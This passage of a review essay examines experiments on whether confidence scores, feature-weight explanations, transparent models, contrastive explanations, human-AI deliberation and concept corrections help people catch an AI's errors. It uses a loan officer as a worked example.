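| Catch rate, all errors | 26% | 21% | 28% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

People without the AI scored 78.0%. Only the groups that saw a figure for each case did significantly better, and their average scores were also above the AI's own 80%. The statement about overall accuracy seems to have made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, without changing their sensitivity. The accuracy reports in earlier experiments had a similar effect.

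Figures for individual cases did raise sensitivity, but mainly by reducing false alarms. They helped people catch more of the errors that came with a warning but made them miss more of the errors that didn't. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the small rise in the overall catch rate was not statistically significant. Even when shown the AI's accuracy on similar people, participants let through about seven errors in ten.

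The balance depends on how many of the AI's errors come with a low figure, which Behzad and colleagues had fixed at half. If the figure were low for most errors, people would presumably catch more of them, but if it were usually high when the AI was wrong, they might catch fewer than if they had seen no figure.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing participants the AI's accuracy on similar people was slightly better than showing its confidence at helping them decide when to trust it. But the differences between those two groups were not significant, and the confidence group had the higher average score. The groups also did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the AI or how far they believed it knew its own limitations, so people apparently used the figures without feeling better informed.

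Confidence figures don't always help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that they didn't improve accuracy, decision time, workload or trust among people managing uncrewed vehicles with an automated aid. It suggests that confidence figures may matter more when people have a second task and less time to check the advice. That can't explain the income result, because the participants in that study had only one task. But a census record contains little to check an income prediction against, so those participants may have needed the figure more.

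### Few cues and known answers

All of these methods need cases whose true answers are known. In the air-traffic task, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a conflict because they had created the aircraft and the sensor errors. Behzad and colleagues trained their models on about 138,000 people whose incomes were known. Even then, the tree used to detect the forest's mistakes was right only 66% of the time. If that figure applied equally to the forest's errors and its correct answers, in 100 cases the tree would flag about 13 of the 20 errors and 27 of the 80 correct answers. If an overseer rejected every flagged answer, about two-thirds of the rejected answers would be correct.

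The tree also learned from the forest's mistakes on people the forest had been trained on, where the forest was right 90% of the time. The forest's mistakes on new people may follow a different pattern. A bank would have a similar problem whenever its applicants changed, because information about where a model fits the task describes past cases. After a recession, the debt ratio might predict default much better than before. If the screen still showed that the model gave the ratio too much weight, it would lead officers to overrule good recommendations.

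The aids were also simple. Bass and Pritchett could describe how the true probability varied using only two cues, the expected distance between the aircraft and the uncertainty in their positions. People's judgments were harder to describe, and Yoon and colleagues found that a neural network reproduced those of all six participants better than a regression on the two cues did. A modern AI's judgments could easily be harder to describe too. An officer can compare three weights with three better ones, but could hardly do the same with the 517 nodes of the tree that Behzad and colleagues trained.

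## Feature weights and transparent models as explanations

People can read a display of cue weights only if the list is short, and most modern models don't have a short list. The bank could use a transparent model, one simple enough to display in full, such as a regression with a handful of cues. Or it could keep a complex model and use a second method to estimate how much each cue contributed to a particular verdict. Machine-learning researchers call cues features and these estimates feature attributions. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME, which produced the charts in Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiments.

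### How SHAP and LIME arrive at their weights

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the facts about one case, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction (*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, 2019).

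Suppose the bank's model scores applicants out of 100 using only two cues, debts and job history. Half of all applicants have heavy debts, half have a long job history, and the two are unrelated.

| Model's score | Long job history | Short job history |
|---|---|---|
| Light debts | 90 | 50 |
| Heavy debts | 30 | 30 |

The average score is 50. The woman with nine years in one job and heavy debts scores 30, so there are 20 lost points to divide between her two cues. The calculation adds the cues one at a time, in every possible order:

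- Job history first: people with a long job history average 60, so this cue adds 10 points. Her debts then bring the score from 60 down to 30, a loss of 30.
- Debts first: people with heavy debts average 30, a loss of 20. Her job history then changes nothing.

Averaging the two orders gives +5 for job history and −25 for debts, which add up to the missing 20 points.

With two cues this is easy, but with 20 there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown cues, so software usually approximates the answer. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose version of SHAP does so by assuming that the cues are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption is safe for loan files, where cues are usually correlated, and the model in the table isn't linear.

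*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method generates many variations on the case being explained, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions. The cues with the largest weights count as the important ones.

The result depends on which variations go into the fit. If the variations include all four kinds of applicant equally often, the weights are −40 for heavy debts and +20 for a long job history. If they stay close to the woman's own file, so that every applicant has heavy debts, every score is 30 and job history gets a weight of zero. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns LIME users that the fitting process adds its own uncertainty.

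### When the weights misstate the model

An officer who saw +5 or +20 beside "nine years in job" would reasonably conclude that the model had given the woman credit for it, but she would have scored 30 with any job history. If the officer thinks a long job history should count in her favour, the chart hides the fact they should object to. The arithmetic is correct, but SHAP averages over situations in which her debts are unknown. The officer wants to know how the model treats an applicant with heavy debts.

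*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem can be severe. For model types as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and a family of similar methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how a model behaves. This includes identifying irrelevant cues that a model relies on and advising people how to get a different decision. The proof does not establish how often these failures happen. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that for a clearly defined question, running the model again on altered inputs can work better. The officer could change nine years to one, rerun the application and see that the score stays at 30.

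*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate an explanation has to be for people to learn from it, using 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line had random bumps of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the stretch that mattered. The heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, depending on the group, and the remainder fell on an irrelevant stretch beside it. Participants practised on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more.

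| Heatmap's overlap with the right stretch | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answers predicted correctly (guessing: 50%) | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| Participants who could name the right pattern | 14 of 51 | 17 of 51 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 48 |

The drop between 100% and 85% could be due to chance, but below 85% people learned almost nothing. Even with fully correct heatmaps, some participants stayed near chance, while others predicted the AI's answers very well. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched how well they did only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so people with a flawed heatmap may not have realised how little they understood. The experiment tested only whether people could predict the AI's answers, so it doesn't show whether they could catch its errors.

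### Transparent models and the three-bathroom apartment

A transparent model avoids this problem because the weights shown are the ones it uses. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2018) tested whether seeing the weights helps, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for nearly every apartment, the same predicted price. The model appeared to use either all eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The screen either showed the model's weights or hid them. Because the predictions matched, any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the display.

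In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of 12 new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. A control group worked without a model. People who saw the two-cue model's weights guessed its predictions best, and people who saw all eight weights guessed worst. The two-cue group's guesses were $129,000 closer on average. But on the ten of the 12 new apartments that were ordinary, that group didn't follow the model's predictions any more closely than other people did.

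The last two apartments had odd layouts. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this figure than people who couldn't, even though the reason for the mistake was on their screen. Those who saw the two-cue model's weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had a known sale price. People who saw the weights made larger errors on it than people who saw the model with its weights hidden, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

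Being able to predict the model therefore didn't help people catch its errors. The weights seem to have made people less sensitive to these errors rather than more willing to accept the model's predictions in general, since acceptance didn't increase on the ordinary apartments.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave similar results. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they learned anything about the model. This time, those who later saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who saw the closed box.

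Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a screen full of weights may have overloaded people with information and distracted them from the strange layout. Second, in the first two experiments, people could still see their own guess at the model's prediction when they estimated the price. Those who understood the model had guessed high, and seeing that guess may have raised their estimates.

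The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. Showing the weights still made people worse at correcting the model, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message helped people correct the model, and among those who saw it, the weights no longer made a significant difference.

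This result fits the overload explanation but doesn't test it very strictly. The message pointed out exactly what was wrong, so it might have closed the gap whatever the cause, and the researchers didn't track what people looked at. The result is more clearly useful in practice. Without showing anyone the weights, a bank could ask officers to judge each application before they see the model, and could flag unusual files.

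### Highlighted words and acceptance

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviewed several of them and found that the AI alone was nearly always more accurate than people using its help. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, but the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will look helpful.

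Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 users. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was right on 42 of 50 reviews. Others answered 20 law school admission questions, of which the AI got 13 right. A comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For most of the review groups, the explanation highlighted the words that LIME had found most influential. No method could produce reasonable explanations for the admission questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book.

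On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw its answers and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A change in the rejection threshold would produce the same pattern. Highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure made people less likely to accept its answer in those cases, but didn't significantly raise their accuracy.

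The AI in that study was a small language model from 2019. In a later experiment with GPT-4, highlights did less harm but were no more useful. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Highlighting the parts of the praise that met the standard had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance, but a written explanation increased overreliance. The highlights also nearly doubled the time per judgment, from about 6 seconds to 11 among the tutors and from 7 to 13 among the others.

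People may also pay little attention to explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Each person made a first choice, saw the answer of an AI that was right about 11 of 15 students, and chose again. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw the importance of each cue as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

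In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's answer before making their final choice. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the clearly wrong option, and 87% of participants didn't follow it. Some of them may have read the instruction and ignored it. But the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that student, and people generally spent about half as long on answers they already agreed with.

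When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, a d' of only about 0.4 on these cases. People switched much more often with bar charts or text than with no explanation, while highlights had no clear effect. But the charts and text came in a later round with a different AI, so the format may not be the cause. People with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell when the AI was right.

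### Explanations across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either figure. The researchers concluded that the field might do better to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

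The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. They cite a study in which the AI was 73% accurate at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People working alone scored 81% on the birds, and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%.

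In October 2026, the same three researchers published an automated update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Across 420 papers, they found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. This time, explanations went with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This was an exploratory comparison between studies that may differ in other ways. We would also expect this result if explanations only made people accept more answers from an AI that was better than they were. Neither analysis measured how many of the AI's errors people caught.

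Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that people need outcome feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. They reanalysed the 2024 collection and found that participants received this feedback in only 10 of its 74 papers. When participants had explanations but no outcome feedback, human–AI teams scored 0.31 below the better of the human or AI alone. When they had both, the teams scored 0.30 above it, but the uncertainty range included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

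None of the studies in the collection varied outcome feedback at random, so this is only a correlation, and two experiments give reason to doubt that it is causal. Ahn and colleagues assigned outcomes and charts at random and found that combining them had no extra effect. Bansal and colleagues told all participants the right answer after each case, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of confidence scores.

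### When the overseer knows which cues should count

Defenders of feature weights can reply that most of these experiments were too demanding, because participants saw the model's weights without knowing the right ones. An overseer doesn't need to know the right weights to object when a model relies on a cue that is plainly irrelevant or that it isn't allowed to use.

Ribeiro and colleagues had this use in mind for LIME, and they tested whether people could identify why a classifier should not be trusted. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a well-known example, a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 92.4% of test posts, but this was because of a quirk in the dataset, and it would have failed on other writing. The problem was easy to see from a list of the words that drove a few of its predictions, but not from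 the accuracy figure.

But that is a reason to reject the whole classifier, and an overseer usually has to decide about one verdict at a time. A verdict that rests on an irrelevant cue can still be right. Suppose the bank's model is right on 80 of 100 applications. It bases 20 of its verdicts on something irrelevant to repayment, and half of those 20 are right by luck. An officer who rejects exactly those 20 will catch 10 of the model's 20 errors and raise 10 false alarms. The officer's d' would be 1.15, which is a real contribution from someone who knows nothing else about the applicants.

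This depends on an accurate display, though. If the display lists the irrelevant cue for only half of the verdicts that rest on it, and wrongly lists it for 10 of the other 80, the officer will catch about 6 errors and raise about 14 false alarms, and d' will fall below 0.5.

The experiments give the reply mixed support. On the book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, whereas it lowered their accuracy on the other two tasks. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so people shown the explanations may have been able to see that the highlighted words were irrelevant. Bansal and colleagues instead suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

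The apartment experiments are evidence against it. Most people presumably know that a third bathroom adds little to a tiny one-bedroom apartment, and the transparent model showed that it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw that figure did worse than people who didn't. Even when the red message drew their attention to the bathrooms, they did no better than people who saw the message but not the model's weights. Overseers may know that a weight is wrong for a particular case and still not think of it while looking at the screen.

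The reply is stronger for cues such as race and sex, because using them can be unfair even when the verdict is accurate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of this sort by asking 48 people to decide whether to grant parole, using profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was against an ethnic group and how much each cue contributed to the bias.

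The average gap between people's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. The gap between male and female candidates fell from 24 points to 17 and then 11. The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI or their overall accuracy, which stayed at about 60%.

These gaps should shrink anyway as the number of decisions rises. By chance alone, someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The whole improvement could therefore come from the study's design. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort their results, but the figures are quite close to those expected from unbiased judges.

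The experiment also couldn't have shown whether the charts helped people catch more errors. The researchers generated the charts at random and made the recommendations right half the time, so a chart gave no information about which recommendations were wrong.

A model can also discriminate without giving any weight to race or sex, because other cues may stand in for them. If women in a bank's records tend to have shorter job histories, a model that isn't given an applicant's sex can still score women lower, and a display of its weights would show only an ordinary-looking weight on job history.

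An officer is also least likely to examine the weights behind a verdict they already agree with, so an illegitimate cue could go unnoticed in the files that the bank closes fastest. If the cue is one of the model's inputs, the bank can test for its influence without relying on officers to notice it. For example, it can change the applicant's sex on a thousand old files, rerun the model and count how many verdicts change.

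## Setting the human's weights beside the AI's

When a display shows only the model's weights, the loan officer has to work out where the model's policy differs from their own. Hammond and Brehmer's POLICY program compared two people's policies in the 1970s, and several newer systems compare a person's policy with an AI's. Some of these only explain the difference, while others let the person argue with the AI about it or change how the AI works.

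### Explaining only the difference

Someone who would have chosen differently from an AI wants to know why its choice is better than theirs. Most explanations instead list everything in favour of the AI's choice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains only the differences between the two choices.

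Their task was to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional person with a given age, fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's rankings and another from the choices of laypeople. The system then works in four steps:

1. It predicts, from the lay weights, which exercise most people would choose.
2. It scores that exercise and the AI's recommendation on each feature, using the expert's weights.
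3. It subtracts one set of scores from the other.
4. It passes the differences to GPT-4, which writes them up as a short explanation.

For example, Natalie is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes to exercise indoors. The system predicts that most people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. With invented numbers for three features, the subtraction might look like this:

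| | Muscle | Flexibility | Indoors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's weight | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| How well pilates fits | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | |
| How well resistance training fits | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Pilates, weight × fit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Resistance training, weight × fit | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference | −1 | +3 | 0 | +2 |

The explanation would be that pilates does much more for flexibility, although resistance training builds more muscle. It would leave out the indoor setting, which suits both exercises.

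If the lay weights are 4, 1 and 1, resistance training scores 5 and pilates 4, so the system predicts that people will choose resistance training. But it uses the lay weights only for that prediction, and never shows people that they give muscle twice as much weight as the expert does. Someone who chose resistance training because they had never heard of pilates would see the same explanation.

### More skill, but no more errors caught

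Buçinca and colleagues tested the system on 628 people. Each person worked alone to choose exercises for five characters, then chose for 14 more with or without an AI's help, and then for another five alone. The AI was right about ten of the 14. The table shows the main results, adjusted for how well people did on the first five characters.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Contrast with predicted choice | Contrast with person's own choice |
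|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices alone, afterwards | 32% | 39% | 47% | 43% |
| Right choices during the middle 14 | 31% | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| AI's wrong answers accepted | | 58% | 58% | 59% |

People who saw contrasts with the choice they were predicted to make learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. Contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise produced a smaller gain, to 41%. Asking people for their own choice first taught them no more than predicting it did and left them feeling less competent, even though it should have given the most relevant comparison.

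None of the explanations made people better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people across all the groups that had it chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who judged the same characters without it. Even when they rejected a wrong answer, they usually picked another wrong exercise. The averages imply that they rejected about 42% of wrong recommendations and 27% of right ones, which gives a d' of roughly 0.4.

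The design made these errors hard to catch. Whenever the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the system contrasted this with their next most likely wrong choice, so neither option was correct. Contrasts might work better when the alternative is correct, but this experiment didn't test that.

The gain in skill also depended on whose weights the explanations used. These were the expert's, so people received good information about the task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that in other fields the weights could come from the predictive model behind the recommendations. A loan officer, for example, would then risk adopting the model's mistakes.

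### Arguing factor by factor

Even with an explanation of the difference, the officer must still accept or reject the AI's answer as a whole. The system in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lets people dispute parts of the answer. The person and the AI each state how much each factor raises or lowers the chance of a given result. They then discuss the factors on which they differ, and either can revise their figures.

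The researchers tried this with graduate admissions. A simple statistical model supplied the AI's figures, calculated with SHAP, and GPT-3.5 carried on the conversation using facts from the model and its data. Suppose the AI says that an applicant's grades raise the chance of admission by 13 percentage points, and the person thinks they lower it by 5. After the person has argued their case, the AI moves to a weighted average of the two:

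new AI figure = [(1 − U) × AI's figure + S × person's figure] / (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1. With U at 0.2 and S at 0.4, the AI's figure falls from +13 to +7. An AI with no uncertainty would move at most halfway, however good the argument. The language model grades S on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence, so a well-argued mistake could make the AI less accurate.

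In the experiment, 48 people deliberated with the AI, 51 saw its recommendation and the figures behind it, and 54 worked alone. All of them had been admitted to an American graduate programme. Both groups with an AI made a first judgment before seeing its answer. The model was normally right 80% of the time, but the researchers chose four difficult applicants on whom it was right only about half the time. The table's values for d' and c are rough estimates from the average rates.

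| | Explanation only | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Catch rate | 35% | 53% |
| False-alarm rate | 29% | 32% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Rejection threshold (c) | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Median weight on advice | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who deliberated caught significantly more of the AI's errors without a significantly higher false-alarm rate. Overseers need this combination, and few of the displays in earlier experiments produced it. But with four applicants, the whole difference in catch rates is based on about two mistakes by the AI.

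It is also unclear how much the discussion itself contributed. People who deliberated hardly moved towards the AI, and they were not significantly more accurate than people who had no AI. They may mostly have kept their own first judgments, while the AI's explanations persuaded the other group to abandon theirs. They had also rated every factor before seeing the AI's view and spent seven times as long on each decision, and either of these could have helped without any conversation.

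The results also do not show that deliberation would be worthwhile with a better AI. If the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same while the AI was right 80% of the time, people would decide correctly about 65% of the time with deliberation and 64% without. Both figures are far below the AI's own accuracy. The rates would probably change on easier cases, but Ma and colleagues did not test any.

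The conversations did expose one illegitimate cue, which was where an applicant came from. The model added 11 points to an applicant's chances for coming from the United States and subtracted 4 for coming from Asia. Of the 48 people who deliberated, 15 objected to such biases. One asked the AI, "Why does their country matter?" The other 33 apparently did not object, even though their screens showed the figures for each factor.

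### Which difference to examine

Each case takes nearly four minutes, so an overseer can't discuss everything. Ma and colleagues' system drew attention to factors on which the two sides differed by at least 15 percentage points. However, *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large gap can be a poor reason to ask for human judgment.

They consider an AI that rates every factor of a case and a person who has time to rate only a few. Under a linear model, the value of having the person rate one factor is:

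value = (effect on the outcome)² × (variance in the person's rating that the AI's ratings don't explain)

Suppose a bank's AI and its officers rate three aspects of each loan application out of 10. The AI always rates job security exactly three points lower than the officers do. On the other two aspects its ratings are right on average but miss some of the variation in the officers' ratings. In these invented figures, the effect is how much one point of the unexplained part changes a repayment score:

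| | Average gap | Unexplained standard deviation | Effect on outcome | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job security | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neatness of the application | 1.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Repayment plan | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Job security has the largest gap, but asking an officer about it is pointless because the bank can add three points to the AI's rating instead. The two sides often disagree about neatness, which hardly affects repayment. The officer's time is best spent on the repayment plan, even though it has the smallest gap.

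Tan and colleagues applied the rule to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Two language models rated every paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a third rated 1,995 of them. The researchers used the ratings to predict the average score that human reviewers had given each paper. Predictions from GPT-5-mini's ratings alone were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human ratings of three aspects chosen by the rule reduced the error to 0.475, slightly less than the 0.481 with human ratings of all ten.

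The alternatives did much worse. When two human ratings were allowed, asking about the aspects with the largest predicted disagreement gave an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the rule did. Choosing aspects only by their effect on the outcome was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons.

The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality, and significance. So the study supports a fixed checklist, but it doesn't show that choosing different aspects for different papers helps. It also used old reviews rather than live reviewers. A language model extracted the human ratings from those reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from the same reviews. When the researchers instead used one reviewer's ratings to predict the other reviewers' scores, two aspects still provided 86% to 94% of the improvement that all ten provided.

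The rule showed where human ratings helped to predict other people's verdicts. Those verdicts may be wrong, which is a more serious limitation for catching errors. A bank could avoid this by fitting the rule to repayment records instead.

The rule also overlooks rare problems. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human ratings of that aspect barely varied and the rule never selected it. But an overseer may be there to catch rare, serious problems. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always check such factors, and found that reserving one extra question for ethics made the predictions only slightly less accurate.

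### Borrowing a disagreement from another model

All these methods work only when the person and the AI differ. If the officer and the model overlooked the same thing, comparing their weights won't reveal it. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tried to get the missing objection from a second model that disagreed with the first.

In their experiment, 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the verdict of a model that was 87% accurate in general but wrong on eight of these 20 reviews. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw the words that LIME identified as supporting it. A third group saw those words, then a second model's opposite verdict and the words supporting it. The last group saw words for and against the verdict, all from the first model.

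People who saw the dissenting model accepted significantly fewer wrong verdicts than people who saw only the supporting words. They also accepted fewer than people who saw both kinds of evidence from one model, so the effect didn't come just from seeing arguments on both sides. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

If accuracy stays exactly the same, people must reject one more right answer for each additional error they catch. The stable accuracy therefore doesn't support Reingold and colleagues' view that the dissent did more than make people reject more right answers. Another 45 people later judged the same reviews alone and were right 61% of the time, about as often as the groups with a model. They also agreed with the first model about as often as people who saw the dissent, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. The dissent seems to have cancelled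 the first model's influence and returned people to their own judgment.

Whether a second model disagrees at all may be the most useful thing about it, but the experiment left this out. The researchers chose only reviews on which the models disagreed, so participants saw an objection to every verdict and couldn't use its presence as a warning.

A second model's disagreement would normally be a good sign of error. In a separate test on 320 reviews, the first model made 38 errors, and a second model trained in the ordinary way disagreed with about 15 of them and with 12 or 13 of the 282 right verdicts. An overseer who rejected every verdict the second model disagreed with would catch 40% of the errors and wrongly reject about 4% of the right verdicts, for a d' of roughly 1.5, without reading either argument. The overseer would miss the other 23 or so errors because both models made them.

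### Who should change

When the officer and the model weigh a cue differently, the bank can also change the model. Suppose the best weights for predicting repayment again lie between the officer's and the model's, at 0.48 for years in the job, 0.60 for income and 0.64 for low debt. The table shows what happens if the bank moves the model's weights halfway to the officer's, or all the way. The figures are based on the assumptions of the earlier example with these weights, and on two more, that the cues are uncorrelated and that the officer's policy stays the same.

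| | Model as built | Halfway | Officer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on job, income and low debt | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6, 0 |
| Model's right verdicts, of 100 | 68 | 70 | 65 |
| Model's errors that the officer's own verdict contradicts | 18 of 32 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 35 |
| Model's right verdicts that it contradicts | 21 | 12 | 0 |

Moving the model's weights halfway toward the officer's makes the model more accurate than either the model or the officer was before. But it also removes most of the disagreements that could have helped someone notice the remaining errors, as happens when an officer adopts the model's weights. A bank that corrects its model this way should therefore ask someone whose views did not shape the correction to check the model.

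The benefit also depends on the officer having knowledge that the model lacks. If the model's weights had already been the best, moving them halfway to the officer's would have produced about four fewer correct verdicts in every 100.

### Correcting what the AI has misread

An overseer can also correct the AI's reading of one case without changing its weights. A concept bottleneck model allows this because it first estimates concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has a hooked beak, and then bases its answer on those estimates. A person who sees a wrong estimate can change it, and the model recalculates its answer.

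Perfect corrections usually make the model more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced the method and tested it on medical data by replacing the model's estimates with the true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening the concepts actually present in each image raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 81.7% to 87.1%. The corrections fixed 41% of the model's errors and changed under 3% of its right answers. Scrambling which concepts were strengthened removed the gain.

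The choice of which concepts to check also matters. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) used a second model to identify the concepts most relevant to a prediction. On a set of bird images, seven corrections chosen this way brought accuracy to the level the ordinary linear version reached after 30.

Real people made much less difference. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave such a model to 12 people with expertise in dermatology, who each judged ten images of skin conditions. Seven of them adjusted concepts a total of 93 times, but only 14 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments often made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the diagnoses. The people who made adjustments were right in their own diagnoses 79% of the time,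 compared with 78% for the others.

One reason may be that the model and the experts weighted the concepts differently. If a dermatologist corrects a feature they consider decisive but the model barely uses, the diagnosis stays the same. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a more extreme case, in which a model's concepts matched the true ones so poorly that correcting them increased its errors slightly.

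Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from one of two models. In testing, the better model chose the right move 99% of the time and the worse one 81%. Adjusting concepts seemed to help only with the worse model. Among people who saw its concepts without any highlighting of the image, those who adjusted them played correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% for those who could have but didn't. With the better model, the figures were 84% and 87%. People chose whether to adjust the concepts, so those who did may have been more attentive players. The overall effect on accuracy was not significant.

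### Rewriting the AI's rules and reasoning

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CoExplain, that lets people rewrite an AI's policy, whereas correcting cases one at a time leaves the policy unchanged. CoExplain displays a neural network's behaviour as a decision tree. When someone edits the tree, the system converts it back into a network and can then suggest better cut-off values or a different order for the tree's questions.

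In a preliminary study, 14 students wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They could see a guideline rule that was more accurate than theirs, but most preferred rules that matched their own thinking. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Many edited their rules several times and still struggled to reach satisfactory accuracy.

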